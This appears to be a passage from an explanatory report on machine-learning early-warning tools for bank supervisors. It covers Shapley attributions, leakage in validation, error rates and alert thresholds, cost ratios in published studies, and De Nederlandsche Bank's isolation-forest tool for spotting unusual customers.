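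A model can save supervisors the most time on small banks because there are so many of them, but the standard ratios work less well there. The researchers suggest that the ratios may suit business models that are more common among large banks, so size itself may not be the cause. The credit-union models ranked some very small lenders well using their returns, which fits that explanation. An authority could build separate models for different kinds of bank, though each would have fewer cases to learn from. It could also include size as a predictor, as Suss and Treitel did, so that a random forest can use different rules for large and small banks.

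### Sharing out a prediction among its predictors

When a model raises an alert, the analyst will want to know why. Nobody can tell by inspecting a random forest, so Suss and Treitel used Shapley values, a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here, the values measure how much each predictor contributes to the difference between the prediction for one bank and the average prediction.

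Suppose a model uses only capital and liquidity (the numbers are invented). Its predicted risk for a bank is 0.20 with neither figure known, 0.35 with capital only, 0.25 with liquidity only and 0.60 with both. The two predictors have to share the increase of 0.40. How much each one adds depends on which becomes known first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Capital adds | Liquidity adds |
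|---|---|---|
| Capital first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Liquidity first | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Capital is credited with 0.25 and liquidity with 0.15, which add up to 0.40. For any number of predictors p, the Shapley value of predictor k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

S is a set of predictors that does not include k, |S| is the number of predictors in it, and f(S) is the predicted risk when only those predictors are known. The second bracket is what k adds to the predicted risk when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the predictors in which exactly the members of S come before k. The sum covers every possible S. In the example, S is either empty or contains only the other predictor, and each case has a weight of one half.

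A forest cannot make a prediction with a figure missing, so an "unknown" figure is usually filled in with values from other banks, many times over, and the predictions are averaged. This can create banks that are very unlikely to exist, such as one with the loan book of a building society and the funding of an investment bank. With 31 predictors, there are also more than a billion sets S for each predictor. Suss and Treitel therefore estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of these sets, and a second run would give slightly different results.

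### Why workers' pay came first

Suss and Treitel measured each predictor's overall importance by averaging its Shapley values across all the test observations, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the random forest, average real earnings came first with 17% of the total importance, ahead of inflation at 9% and bank size at 8%. Real earnings ranked much lower in the logistic regression.

The researchers explained the difference by interactions, which occur when the effect of one predictor depends on another. In the two-predictor example, capital alone adds 0.15 and liquidity alone adds 0.05, so the prediction would be 0.40 without an interaction, but it is 0.60. The extra 0.20 arises only when both figures are known, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them.

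An ordinary logistic regression leaves interactions out unless somebody adds them, whereas a tree can pick them up from the data. In one example tree from the study, the first question was whether real earnings had grown by more than 4% the year before. If they had, the tree classed a bank with a tier 1 capital ratio above 9.8% as sound. (Tier 1 is a standard measure of good-quality capital.)

Suss and Treitel used the H-statistic to measure the share of variation in the predictions that comes from one predictor's interactions with all the others. Real earnings scored highest, interacting most strongly with unemployment and share prices, and then with how a bank funded its loans. This explains why real earnings contributed so much more to the forest's predictions, but it does not prove that bank distress works the same way. The study covered only 26 quarters, so the data contained at most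 26 different values for real earnings. The forest may partly have used them to identify the stage of the crisis each observation came from.

The ranking is also less helpful to a supervisor than it looks. The five economic measures account for about 43% of the total importance, but in any one quarter they are the same for every bank, so they can affect how banks rank against each other only by changing how much each bank's own figures count. An analyst who learns that an alert is mainly due to falling wages knows that the economy is weak, but not what to ask the bank.

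### Why an attribution is not a cause

In the example, capital is credited with 0.25 of the bank's predicted risk, but replacing the bank's capital figure with typical ones lowers the prediction by 0.35, from 0.60 to 0.25, which is the model's prediction when only liquidity is known. The two amounts differ because the Shapley value averages capital's effect over two orders, one where capital is added before liquidity and one where it is added after. Only the second corresponds to the supervisor's question of how much the predicted risk would fall if capital were raised to a normal level.

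Even the 0.35 is only a change in the prediction. The bank may be short of capital because it has lent carelessly for years. New money from shareholders would then absorb some losses but not improve the lending. Or the bank might raise its capital ratio by selling its best loans, and end up weaker. The model learned from banks that had high or low capital for many reasons, and it has no information about what happens when a supervisor orders a bank to raise more.

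Suss and Treitel's own results show how a causal reading could wrongly suggest that capital makes banks dangerous. In their logistic regression, a tier 1 ratio one standard deviation higher went with 39% higher odds of distress a year later, with the other predictors held constant. Those predictors included each bank's buffer above its required capital, and a bigger buffer went with lower odds. If two banks have similar buffers, the one with more capital probably has the higher requirement, and supervisors tend to set higher requirements for banks they consider risky. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for the result.

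Similarly, banks that paid more interest on their funding had lower odds of distress. Interest rates were high before the crisis, when scores were low, and close to zero for most of the period when scores were high. Funding cost may therefore have given the model more information about the date than about the bank. A supervisor who treated the correlation as causal would wrongly advise banks to pay more for funding.

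Suss and Treitel note that supervisors may want to know how raising capital or liquidity would affect a bank's risk, and that this is much easier to calculate with a linear model such as logistic regression. But the tier 1 result shows that the calculation can give the wrong answer. A better estimate would come from comparing similar banks, some of which had to raise capital for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as a new rule that applied only above a certain size.

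An attribution is more useful for checking an alert. If liquidity accounts for most of the attribution, the analyst knows which lines of the return to check for mistakes and what to ask the bank's treasurer.

### When is a less explainable model acceptable?

Suss and Treitel judged their models on both performance and transparency. They accepted that the random forest's loss of transparency could outweigh its gain in accuracy, depending on what a regulator needs.

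The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, has examined this trade-off for the models that banks and insurers use. Its paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works inside, as with a small decision tree. It is explainable if a person can say why it produced a particular output, even when its workings are too complicated to follow. Shapley values can make a random forest more explainable, but not interpretable.

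Another method is the counterfactual explanation, which finds the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the output. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have approved the mortgage if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. A third method, called LIME, changes the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the results to show which inputs matter most near the case being explained.

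Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of explanation methods. An explanation may misrepresent what the model did, or change drastically after a small change in the data. There is also no agreed way to tell whether an explanation is correct. A plausible but wrong explanation is probably the worst case, because it may stop people from looking further.

They nevertheless argue that regulators should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their standards for explanation if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. A bank barred from using its most accurate model could misjudge its risks, which is bad for its customers and for financial stability. Before using a complex model, developers would have to show how much better it performs than a simpler one across a range of scenarios. Regulators would allow the exception only where the shortfall in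 explanation was limited, and would consider how much harm the model could do. Firms would also need safeguards, such as repeated tests of whether the outputs are stable, closer human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions.

They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks or setting a stricter lower limit on the resulting requirement. A bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe, and a supervisor who cannot understand the model will find it hard to tell whether it is accurate or just favours the bank. The ECB took a similar position when it revised its guide to banks' internal models in July 2025. It said that models using machine learning should be adequately explainable and that their performance should justify their complexity.

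American regulators have moved towards less prescriptive guidance. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on models in place since 2011, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC issued a framework for examiners that deals mainly with those systems. It suggests that examiners give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to technical sophistication, since a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

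Much of this reasoning about models at regulated firms also applies to supervisors' own tools. If an early-warning model only helps decide which returns an analyst reads first, a mistaken alert wastes a few hours of work, and the case for using the more accurate model is strong. That case is weaker if the authority wants to use the output to justify a demand on the bank, because it may then have a legal duty to give reasons. Supervisors still need to know when a model is wrong, even though they lack a bank's motive to choose a flattering one.

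Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine their traditional models. A bank supervisor could similarly run a random forest alongside a logistic regression. When the two disagree sharply about a bank, an analyst can look for an interaction between variables that the regression did not capture, or for a quirk of the data that distorted the forest's prediction.

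## How should the model be scored, and when should it raise an alert?

Before relying on an early-warning model, an authority has to test it on cases that were not used to build it, and several common testing methods overstate how well the model performs. The authority also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. That choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a weak bank than to flag a sound one, which no test can determine.

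### What the measures tell a supervisor

Take five invented banks and a model's predictions for them:

| Bank | Predicted probability of distress | Distressed a year later? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes |
| B | 60% | No |
| C | 40% | Yes |
| D | 30% | No |
| E | 10% | No |

With a threshold of 50%, the model raises alerts for A and B. It misses C, one of the two distressed banks, so its false negative rate is 50%. It also flags B, one of the three sound banks, so its false positive rate is 33%. A head of supervision needs the false negative rate to know what share of distressed banks the model will miss, and the false positive rate to know what share of sound banks staff will examine unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold can reduce the false negative rate but not the false positive rate.

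Both rates change with the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of distressed banks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random distressed bank has a higher predicted probability than a random sound one, which is the figure the credit-union researchers calculated. The five banks form six such pairs, and the model orders five of them correctly, so its AUC is 83%. An authority with staff to visit only 20 banks should care most about the AUC, because it needs the riskiest banks at the top of the list.

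The AUC does not show whether the probabilities themselves are right. Halving all five would leave it at 83%. The Brier score does take their size into account:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a distressed bank and 0 for a sound one. A perfect model scores 0. The model in the example scores 0.17, and would score 0.22 if all its probabilities were halved. The score matters to a supervisor who wants to use the probabilities themselves, for instance to compare a 30% risk at one bank with the cost of an inspection. It needs to be compared with the score of a model that gives every bank the same probability, equal to the prevalence p. That model would score p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 in the example, where two banks in five are distressed, but only 0.03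 when 3% are, so a score of 0.10 would be good in the first case and poor in the second.

Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is best ignored. If 2% of banks are distressed, a model that never raises an alert is right 98% of the time.

### Why a random test flatters the model

*Data leakage* makes a model's test easier than the real task. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, defines it as developing a model with information that would not be available when the prediction is made. A predictor recorded after the bank got into trouble is an obvious example. Splitting the data carelessly can also cause leakage.

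Bank data usually contain the same banks quarter after quarter. If supervisors scored a lender at 9 throughout 2010, a random split might put three of those quarters in the training data and the fourth in the test data. The lender's size, capital and mix of loans hardly change within a year, so a flexible model can memorise that this combination of figures goes with distress. It will then be right about the fourth quarter without having learned anything that helps with an unfamiliar bank. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) calls this cross-sectional leakage. A random split of bank-quarters also causes what the paper calls temporal leakage, where information from later periods helps a model predict earlier ones.

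Suss and Treitel had good reason to worry about this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between different quarters of the same bank was 0.32, and between different banks in the same quarter it was 0.30. They therefore held out banks and quarters together:

1. They divided the 26 quarters at random into five groups and set one group aside.
2. They divided the banks at random into five groups and set one of those aside too.
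3. They trained each model on the remaining banks in the remaining quarters, about 64% of the data.
4. They tested it on the excluded banks in the excluded quarters, about 4% of the data.

The researchers tested each model on all 25 pairings of a group of quarters with a group of banks. They repeated this nine more times with new random groups, which gave 250 test estimates for each model. They chose technical settings, such as the number of trees in a boosting model, using only the training data.

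This is stricter than most earlier work, but some leakage probably remained. The economic predictors were yearly changes, so the figures for two neighbouring quarters overlapped by nine months, and most test quarters had a neighbour in the training data. The models could also learn from 2011 data when predicting 2008. Suss and Treitel accepted this because they wanted to learn as much as possible from a small dataset. As a check, they trained the models on eight consecutive quarters and tested them on the next four, over 15 successive windows. All the models did substantially worse on this test. The random forest still performed best, but its lead over boosting was no longer statistically significant.

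They attributed the drop to the smaller training samples and to changes in prevalence, which differed by an average of 18.4 percentage points between the training and test periods. A supervisor using the model would face such changes too, so this check is probably a better guide to real performance than the published error rates, which come from the easier main test.

Holding out whole banks from training could be too strict for some purposes. Supervisors have usually followed a bank for years, so a model in daily use would have seen its earlier returns. But testing on familiar banks would give the model even more credit for flagging banks that supervisors already know are in distress.

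### Four models at two thresholds

Suss and Treitel reported error rates for their four best models: the random forest, logistic regression, boosting and a support vector machine. Boosting grows trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine finds the boundary, often curved, that best separates distressed banks from sound ones.

| Model | Missed at 50% threshold | Falsely flagged at 50% | Missed at 25% threshold | Falsely flagged at 25% |
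|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.7% | 33.6% | 2.2% | 73.0% |
| Boosting | 17.2% | 34.3% | 6.1% | 61.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.0% | 33.2% | 6.7% | 55.5% |
| Support vector machine | 21.9% | 30.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% |

"Missed" is the false negative rate, and "falsely flagged" is the false positive rate. The forest missed the fewest distressed banks at both thresholds, and the support vector machine flagged the fewest sound ones. At high thresholds the order reversed, so no model was best at every threshold. The forest had the highest AUC by a statistically significant margin. It also had the lowest Brier score, though its lead over boosting on that measure was marginal.

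A model can miss fewer distressed banks by flagging more banks overall. At the 25% threshold, the forest flagged far more than the other models, including 73% of sound banks, but the extra alerts explain only part of its lower miss rate. If the logistic regression had raised extra alerts at random until it also flagged 73% of sound banks, it would still have missed about 4% of distressed banks, nearly twice as many as the forest.

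At the 50% threshold, the forest is only modestly better than logistic regression. It would catch 33 more of every 1,000 distressed banks, but would also wrongly flag 4 more of every 1,000 sound banks. That gain may not justify the loss of transparency.

### One thousand banks in a crisis and in calmer years

False negative and false positive rates alone do not show how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of observations that are distressed. In Suss and Treitel's data, 56.7% of observations counted as distressed. In a calmer banking system, the share might be 2%. The table applies the forest's error rates to 1,000 banks at each prevalence, assuming the rates stay the same. Fractions of a bank in the table are averages.

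| | Crisis, 50% threshold | Crisis, 25% threshold | Calm, 50% threshold | Calm, 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed banks | 567 | 567 | 20 | 20 |
| Sound banks | 433 | 433 | 980 | 980 |
| Distressed banks caught | 472.3 | 554.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Distressed banks missed | 94.7 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Sound banks flagged | 145.5 | 316.1 | 329.3 | 715.4 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 76% | 64% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

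With the 50% threshold in the crisis, 472.3 of the 617.8 alerts are correct. In the calm system, only 16.7 of 346 are correct. The model is no worse at telling sound banks from unsound ones there, but there are many more sound banks to flag by mistake.

Prevalence also changes which threshold is better. In the crisis, moving from 50% to 25% catches 82.2 more distressed banks and flags 170.6 more sound ones. The move is worthwhile if missing a distressed bank costs more than 170.6 / 82.2, or about 2 times as much as a false alarm. In the calm system, the same move catches 2.9 more distressed banks and flags 386.1 more sound ones, so a missed bank would have to cost about 133 times as much. The general formula is:

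break-even cost ratio = (rise in false positive rate / fall in false negative rate) × (sound banks / distressed banks)

The first part is 0.394 / 0.145, or 2.7, in both situations, so the whole difference comes from the second, which is 433 / 567 in the crisis and 980 / 20 in the calm system. In the calm system, even the 50% threshold would be worth using only if a missed bank cost at least about 20 times as much as a false alarm (329.3 / 16.7). Otherwise the authority would do better to ignore the model.

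In practice the error rates would change. The forest relied heavily on economic figures, so in good years it would probably give most banks lower probabilities, flagging fewer sound banks but missing more distressed ones. The few banks that got into trouble might also have problems very different from those in the crisis cases, such as a dishonest manager. But the false positive rate would have to fall a long way to offset distressed banks being rarer. For half the alerts to be right in the calm system, it would have to fall from 33.6% to 1.7%, assuming the model still caught the same share of distressed banks.

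### Who should set the cost ratio?

If a model's probabilities are accurate and missing a failing bank is R times as bad as a false alarm, the model should raise an alert whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1 / (1 + R). With R = 3 the threshold is 25%, and with R = 19 it is 5%. Many programs default to 50%, which is right only if R = 1. An authority that keeps this default is treating a missed failure as no worse than an unnecessary check on a healthy bank, and hardly any supervisor would agree with that.

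Suss and Treitel weighted false negatives against false positives at nine ratios, from 1:1 to 50:1, and did not choose between them. The forest's advantage grew as false negatives were given more weight. They also mentioned that a regulator might reject any false negative rate above 20%, whatever the false positive rate. Such a limit still implies a ratio, which changes with prevalence.

Estimating the ratio is hard, partly because the cost of a missed case is only the part of a bank failure's cost that an alert would have prevented. If supervisors already knew about the bank, or could have done nothing for it, the missing alert cost very little. If the bank was large and a year's warning would have allowed an orderly sale, the missing alert may have cost billions, which is a good reason to set a lower threshold for large banks than for small ones. A false alarm mainly takes up staff time,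 though the bank may also have to spend time answering questions.

In the calm system above, the lower threshold catches three more weak banks but produces 386 extra false alarms. If each takes an analyst two days to dismiss, that is 772 working days, or about three and a half years of one person's time. A data scientist can calculate these figures but is not in a position to judge whether catching three more banks justifies that time, because that depends on which banks they are likely to be, what else the analyst could have done, and how much risk of failure the public should bear. Someone accountable for both missed banks and the staff budget, such as the head of supervision, should choose the threshold. That person should also review it when the prevalence of weak banks changes, since a threshold chosen in a crisis may be unsuitable five years later.

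An authority can instead start from the number of alerts its staff can handle. *Beyond CAMELS ratios* describes a tool that compares American banks with their peers to find unusual ones, then sends the riskiest 10% to analysts. The tool flagged 90% of 21 failures from 2016 to 2025 at least a year ahead. That figure leaves out five other failures, which were caused by fraud, and counting all five as missed would lower it to 73%. A fixed queue is easy to staff, but it produces the same number of alerts in a crisis as in a boom. It also means that the staffing budget implicitly sets the cost ratio, which nobody is likely to discuss.

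### The European Banking Authority's test

In their January 2025 paper, Malikkidou and Strohbach defined distress as too little room above capital, leverage or liquidity requirements. Their data covered 176 large banks from 27 countries, with 3,298 quarterly observations up to the third quarter of 2023. Requiring complete data left 2,371 observations from 108 banks, and 341 of these observations counted as distressed.

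The 7,058 candidate predictors included supervisory and economic indicators, their quarterly and yearly changes, and lags of four to eight quarters. Malikkidou and Strohbach removed those with too many gaps or too little variation, then those with weak links to distress, and finally near-duplicates. They used only training data for this selection, which avoided one source of leakage. The models ended up with 33 predictors, but the numbers the paper gives for each step would leave only 6, so at least one figure must be wrong.

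They compared logistic regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tested each model first on a random 20% of the observations up to mid-2022, and then on the five quarters after that.

| Model | Missed, random test | Falsely flagged, random test | AUC, random test | Missed, later quarters | Falsely flagged, later quarters | AUC, later quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
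| Random forest | 11.9% | 20.1% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 93.2% |
| Boosted trees | 16.4% | 21.1% | 87.8% | 28.6% | 11.1% | 87.8% |
| Neural network | 17.9% | 28.4% | 84.9% | 21.4% | 21.2% | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 19.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 15.6% | 90.7% |

The random test has the weakness that Suss and Treitel tried to avoid. Each bank contributed about 22 observations on average, so nearly every bank in the test data must also have been in the training data, often in the quarters just before and after. The test results are therefore probably too good.

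The later quarters are a fairer test, but they contained only 14 distressed observations out of 430, judging by the published percentages. The forest caught 12 and the logistic regression 10, so the forest's lead is two observations, which may come from the same bank in consecutive quarters. If all 14 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the forest's catch rate would run from 57% to 98%.

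Malikkidou and Strohbach concluded that the forest was the best model overall. But when they changed the forecasting horizon from one year to two, three or six quarters, the boosted trees had a higher AUC than the forest in the later period every time. They also reported that their findings held under a looser definition of distress, but the tables for that check are identical to the main results, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they don't support the claim.

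Distressed observations were rare in the original training data, and a forest trained on that data caught only 27 of the 67 in the random test, with 8 false alarms. Malikkidou and Strohbach then randomly discarded sound observations from the training data until the two groups were balanced (undersampling). The retrained forest caught 59 of the 67, with 63 false alarms. They present this as a large improvement in identifying distress.

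Balancing the data seems to have acted more like a change of threshold. Half the observations in balanced data are distressed, so the forest's probabilities are too high and many more of them pass 50%. The forest became slightly worse at ranking banks, with its AUC falling from 92.3% to 90.5%. Its probabilities became much less accurate, and its Brier score rose from 0.08 to 0.14. In the later quarters the score was 0.11, whereas giving every bank the same 3% probability would have scored 0.03. Keeping the original forest and lowering its threshold would probably have caught about as many distressed banks, and supervisors could still have used its probabilities without correcting them.

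### Other tests on later years

*Predicting bank's distress using AI and NLP on financial news* (Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues, 2025) describes Cassandra, a European Central Bank prototype that uses only news reports to predict distress within two months. The researchers trained it on data from 2007 to 2015, adjusted it on data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 to 2023. Testing on later years was proper, but the test period contained only 7 distress events in 4,958 monthly observations.

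A neural network caught 6 of the 7 cases with 328 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts were right. XGBoost, a popular form of boosting, also caught 6 but with 487 false alarms. A support vector machine caught 3 with no false alarms. Kouris and colleagues preferred the neural network and XGBoost because they considered missed cases more serious than false alarms, and wrote that precision, the share of alerts that are right, was "deprioritized". The neural network caught three more cases than the support vector machine, so its 328 false alarms are worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 109 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of large banks. The false alarms were also spread over more than four years, or only about six a month, which a small team could handle. But the researchers never stated a ratio, and at a ratio of 50 the support vector machine would be the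 better choice.

The catch rate also applies only to banks with enough news coverage, since Kouris and colleagues dropped any bank with fewer than 10 news items in the 60 days before the event.

American data contain far more failures. In an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining and Predicting U.S. Bank Failures, 2001–2024*, Shakiba (2026) trained models on public returns from 2001 to 2010 and tested them on 2011 to 2019 and on 2011 to 2023. The AUC was above 97% in both test periods, and more than half of the observations from the year before a failure were ranked among the riskiest 0.25%. The random forest performed best overall, but only slightly better than logistic regression. *Failing Banks* (2025), which covers American banks in several historical eras, reports lower AUCs of between 64% and 91% when models are tested on later years, depending on the era, the horizon and the predictors.

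Shakiba's figures are much higher than the European ones partly because the task is easier. A bank has often lost much of its capital by the last year before it fails, and this is visible in its returns. Supervisors' scores and narrow capital margins are harder to predict. The American results suggest that when a model has plenty of failures to learn from, the choice between a forest and a logistic regression matters less than the choice of target and threshold.

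### Should authorities publish their cost ratios?

Malikkidou and Strohbach published their weights, Suss and Treitel showed a range, and Kouris and colleagues gave only a general preference. If an authority published the weights for a model its supervisors use, a parliament or an auditor could judge it against a policy announced beforehand when a bank fails without an alert. Otherwise, the inquiry is likely to conclude in hindsight that the threshold was too high, and the authority may respond by flagging almost every bank.

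A ratio of scoring weights can mislead if it is reported without the number of distressed and sound banks. Malikkidou and Strohbach gave a weight of 75% to the share of distressed banks caught and 25% to the share of sound banks correctly left alone. These weights apply to rates, and each distressed bank affects its rate much more than each sound bank does because there are so few distressed banks. In the random test, which had 67 distressed observations and 313 sound ones, a missed bank therefore counted 3 × 313 / 67, or 14 times as much as a false alarm, not 3 times as the weights suggest. In the later quarters, which had 14 distressed observations and 416 sound ones, it counted 3 × 416 / 14, or 89 times as much. The ratio rose sixfold because distressed observations were rarer, not because anyone had decided that missed banks mattered more in 2022.

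Authorities may fear that banks would use the information to avoid alerts. A bank that knew the model's predictors and threshold could adjust its figures just before a reporting date. The cost ratio alone would help it little, because the bank could not work out its own predicted probability. The political objection is more serious. A ratio of 50 to 1 implies that the authority will let some weak banks go unnoticed to save staff time, and a newspaper could make that sound scandalous. But every authority with a limited budget already does this, with or without a model.

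The best compromise is probably to publish the ratio, the assumed prevalence, and the number of alerts and missed cases the authority expects in a typical year, but to keep the predictors, the threshold and the names of flagged banks confidential. In a country with few banks, even the number of alerts could start rumours about which banks were flagged, so the authority should instead give the figures privately to its auditors or a parliamentary committee.

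## What happens between an alert and a supervisory action?

An alert changes nothing at a bank until somebody acts on it. Published accounts of two working tools, one Dutch and one Brazilian, describe what staff do between an alert and any supervisory action.

### Unusual customers at Dutch banks

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, checks banks' defences against money laundering as well as their soundness. Banks must put every customer into a risk category, and DNB's examiners read a sample of customer files to see whether the categories fit. Examiners can read only a few files out of millions, so a lot depends on which ones they pick. This work is called integrity supervision and is separate from prudential supervision, but prudential supervisors have the same problem.

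Supervisors used to pick files with rules they had written themselves. Such rules find only risks that somebody has already thought of. Maijoor (2022), in *Data science for supervision*, a speech he gave as DNB's executive director of supervision, described a rule that looked for several accounts at one address, each with a single deposit a month that somebody withdraws immediately.

DNB therefore built a tool to find unusual customers of any kind. According to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2022* (2023), the team chose unsupervised learning because it wanted to find new risks and lacked suitable past cases with known answers. Building the model took about five months of one person's working time, partly because the data were unfamiliar and had quality problems.

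DNB's slide deck *Data driven (AML) Supervision* (2022) describes how the team first checked the data for gaps and duplicate transactions. Data scientists and supervisors then together chose indicators of how customers behave, such as cash deposited, cash withdrawn and foreign transactions, and calculated them for every customer. After that, they ran an isolation forest, an algorithm that can find only customers who are unusual on the chosen indicators.

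### How an isolation forest works

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate one case from all the others:

1. The program draws a random sample of n customers.
2. It picks one indicator at random, then a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the customers into two groups.
3. It splits each group again in the same way until every customer is alone.
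4. It counts the splits needed to isolate customer x. This number is the path length, h(x).
5. It repeats all this for many trees and averages the path lengths.

Unlike a random forest, an isolation forest has no target to predict, and it makes its cuts at random. Odd customers have short paths because they sit far from everyone else, so a random cut is likely to fall in the gap. In practice the program usually stops each tree early and estimates the rest of the path.

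Take four invented customers whose addresses have 1, 2, 3 and 10 accounts, and suppose this is the only indicator. The first cut can fall anywhere between 1 and 10 with equal probability. Seven-ninths of that range lies between 3 and 10, so there is a 78% chance that the first cut isolates the customer with 10. The standard formula turns the average path into a score:

score = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

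E[h(x)] is the average path length of customer x over all the trees. The number of customers in each tree's sample is n, and c(n) is a yardstick that makes scores comparable between samples of different sizes:

c(n) = 2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This is the average path length if each cut were equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring customers, however far apart. For four customers it is 2.17.

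| Accounts at the address | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.67 |

A customer whose average path equals c(n) scores 0.5, and the score rises towards 1 as the path gets shorter. With 256 customers in each sample, c(n) is 10.2, so a customer isolated after an average of four cuts scores 0.76. The score is not a probability, so 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance of crime.

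With several indicators, the forest can also pick out unusual combinations. Many customers may share an address with a dozen others, for example in a care home, and many may withdraw their wages on payday. If hardly anyone does both, one cut on each indicator can separate the few who do.

However, the method finds unusual accounts, which may not be the criminal ones. If a form of exploitation were common among a bank's customers, the accounts involved would resemble one another and get low scores. The accounts of a careful money launderer who behaved like other customers would also get low scores.

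### Seasonal workers or students?

Maijoor used the rule about shared addresses to show why an unusual pattern needs interpretation. Here are three invented addresses:

| | Family home | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at the address | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Deposits per account each month | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Share withdrawn within two days | 15% | 95% | 90% |

In House A, a subcontractor houses seasonal workers, which is legal. But the subcontractor also withdraws their wages as soon as the money arrives and passes on only a fraction, which is illegal and may be a sign of human trafficking. House B is full of students, who receive a grant or loan once a month and spend it quickly. The forest would give the two houses nearly the same score, because their figures are nearly the same. Maijoor acknowledged that the model could not yet "make a distinction between illegal activities and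 student housing".

An investigator would first check who pays money into the accounts. Deposits from a farm or an employment agency suggest that the holders are workers, and deposits from a student-finance agency suggest that they are students. Being paid wages doesn't show that workers are being exploited, so the investigator would next check who controls the accounts. If one person empties all twelve at the same cash machine within ten minutes, the innocent explanation becomes much less likely. The decisive fact is how much of the wage reaches each worker, but the bank has no record of that once the money is withdrawn, so somebody would have to look at payslips or talk to the workers.

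A DNB examiner has the narrower task of judging how the bank handled the customer, and can begin with the bank's file. If the file records that the residents are students and where their money comes from, a low risk category is probably right. If the bank has no explanation for either house, its controls are weak, even if everyone in House B turns out to be a student. So an outlier with an innocent cause can still be worth examining, unlike most false positives from an early-warning model.

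### From a list of outliers to an examination

DNB could not calculate error rates for the tool because it had no known answers to check the output against, so the team tried it out during an ongoing customer examination. Supervisors looked at the top outliers, said whether each was interesting enough to examine in depth, and compared the result with the bank's risk category. Cambridge SupTech Lab reports that the model worked well, especially for private customers.

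DNB's supervisors combined the forest's outliers with files they selected by hand to form the final sample. This gives some protection against missing crimes that are too common or too well disguised to look unusual. DNB also shared the complete model and its results with the banks concerned.

DNB estimated that selecting files took one person about a week with the tool, down from two weeks. At that rate, it would take around 20 examinations to recover the five months spent building it. The lab rightly warns that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the old method covered only a tiny part of the data and the new one covers all of it.

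The time saved is weak evidence that examiners now read better files. "Interesting enough to examine" is a first impression, and none of these accounts reports how many outliers turned out to be in the wrong risk category. A proper test would mix outliers, hand-picked files and files drawn at random, and hide from examiners how each file was selected. Otherwise, an examiner who trusts the tool too much may look harder for problems in the files it flagged.

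Prudential supervisors also have to interpret what a change in the data means. Suppose a bank's property lending doubles in a quarter. The bank may have bought a portfolio of sound loans from a competitor, or it may have relaxed its lending standards to win business. The figure in the bank's return could be the same in both cases, so a supervisor would have to see the purchase contract or the lending policy to know which had happened.

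DNB now has a tool for this kind of data, FICO, named after two standard sets of European bank returns, FINREP and COREP. It directs supervisors to unusual movements in credit-risk indicators that they would normally ignore, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2024) from DNB's Data Science Hub. A further version replaced an older quarterly process in 2025, and its users told the hub that analysts spend 70% less time identifying outliers, according to DNB's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That figure does not include the time needed to explain the outliers.

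### Who builds the tool, and who keeps it running?

Maijoor concluded that data scientists need supervisors to choose what goes into a model and to interpret what comes out. This raises the question of where the data scientists should work. Their technical knowledge may go out of date if they sit with the supervisors, but in a department of their own they may pursue projects that nobody else needs.

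DNB's answer was the Data Science Hub, a central team set up in 2020 that carries out projects jointly with other departments. Duijm and van Lelyveld (2023) give an insider's account of it in *Experiences, essentials and perspectives for data science*. The hub and the client department agree at the start on the question, the product, the planning and who is responsible for what, then meet regularly during the project. For the customer tool, the supervision department's innovation unit, whose staff know both programming and supervision, acted as a go-between, so supervisors could run the tool themselves in new examinations.

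Duijm and van Lelyveld write that they also saw "countless" promising prototypes at the hub that never came into regular use. Users found it hard to give feedback because the data scientists worked in systems that ordinary staff could not easily open. Some users expected a specialised algorithm to work as smoothly as a phone app. Even successful projects can take years. Dataloop, a system for improving the data that firms report, began in 2018 and went live for insurers in September 2023.

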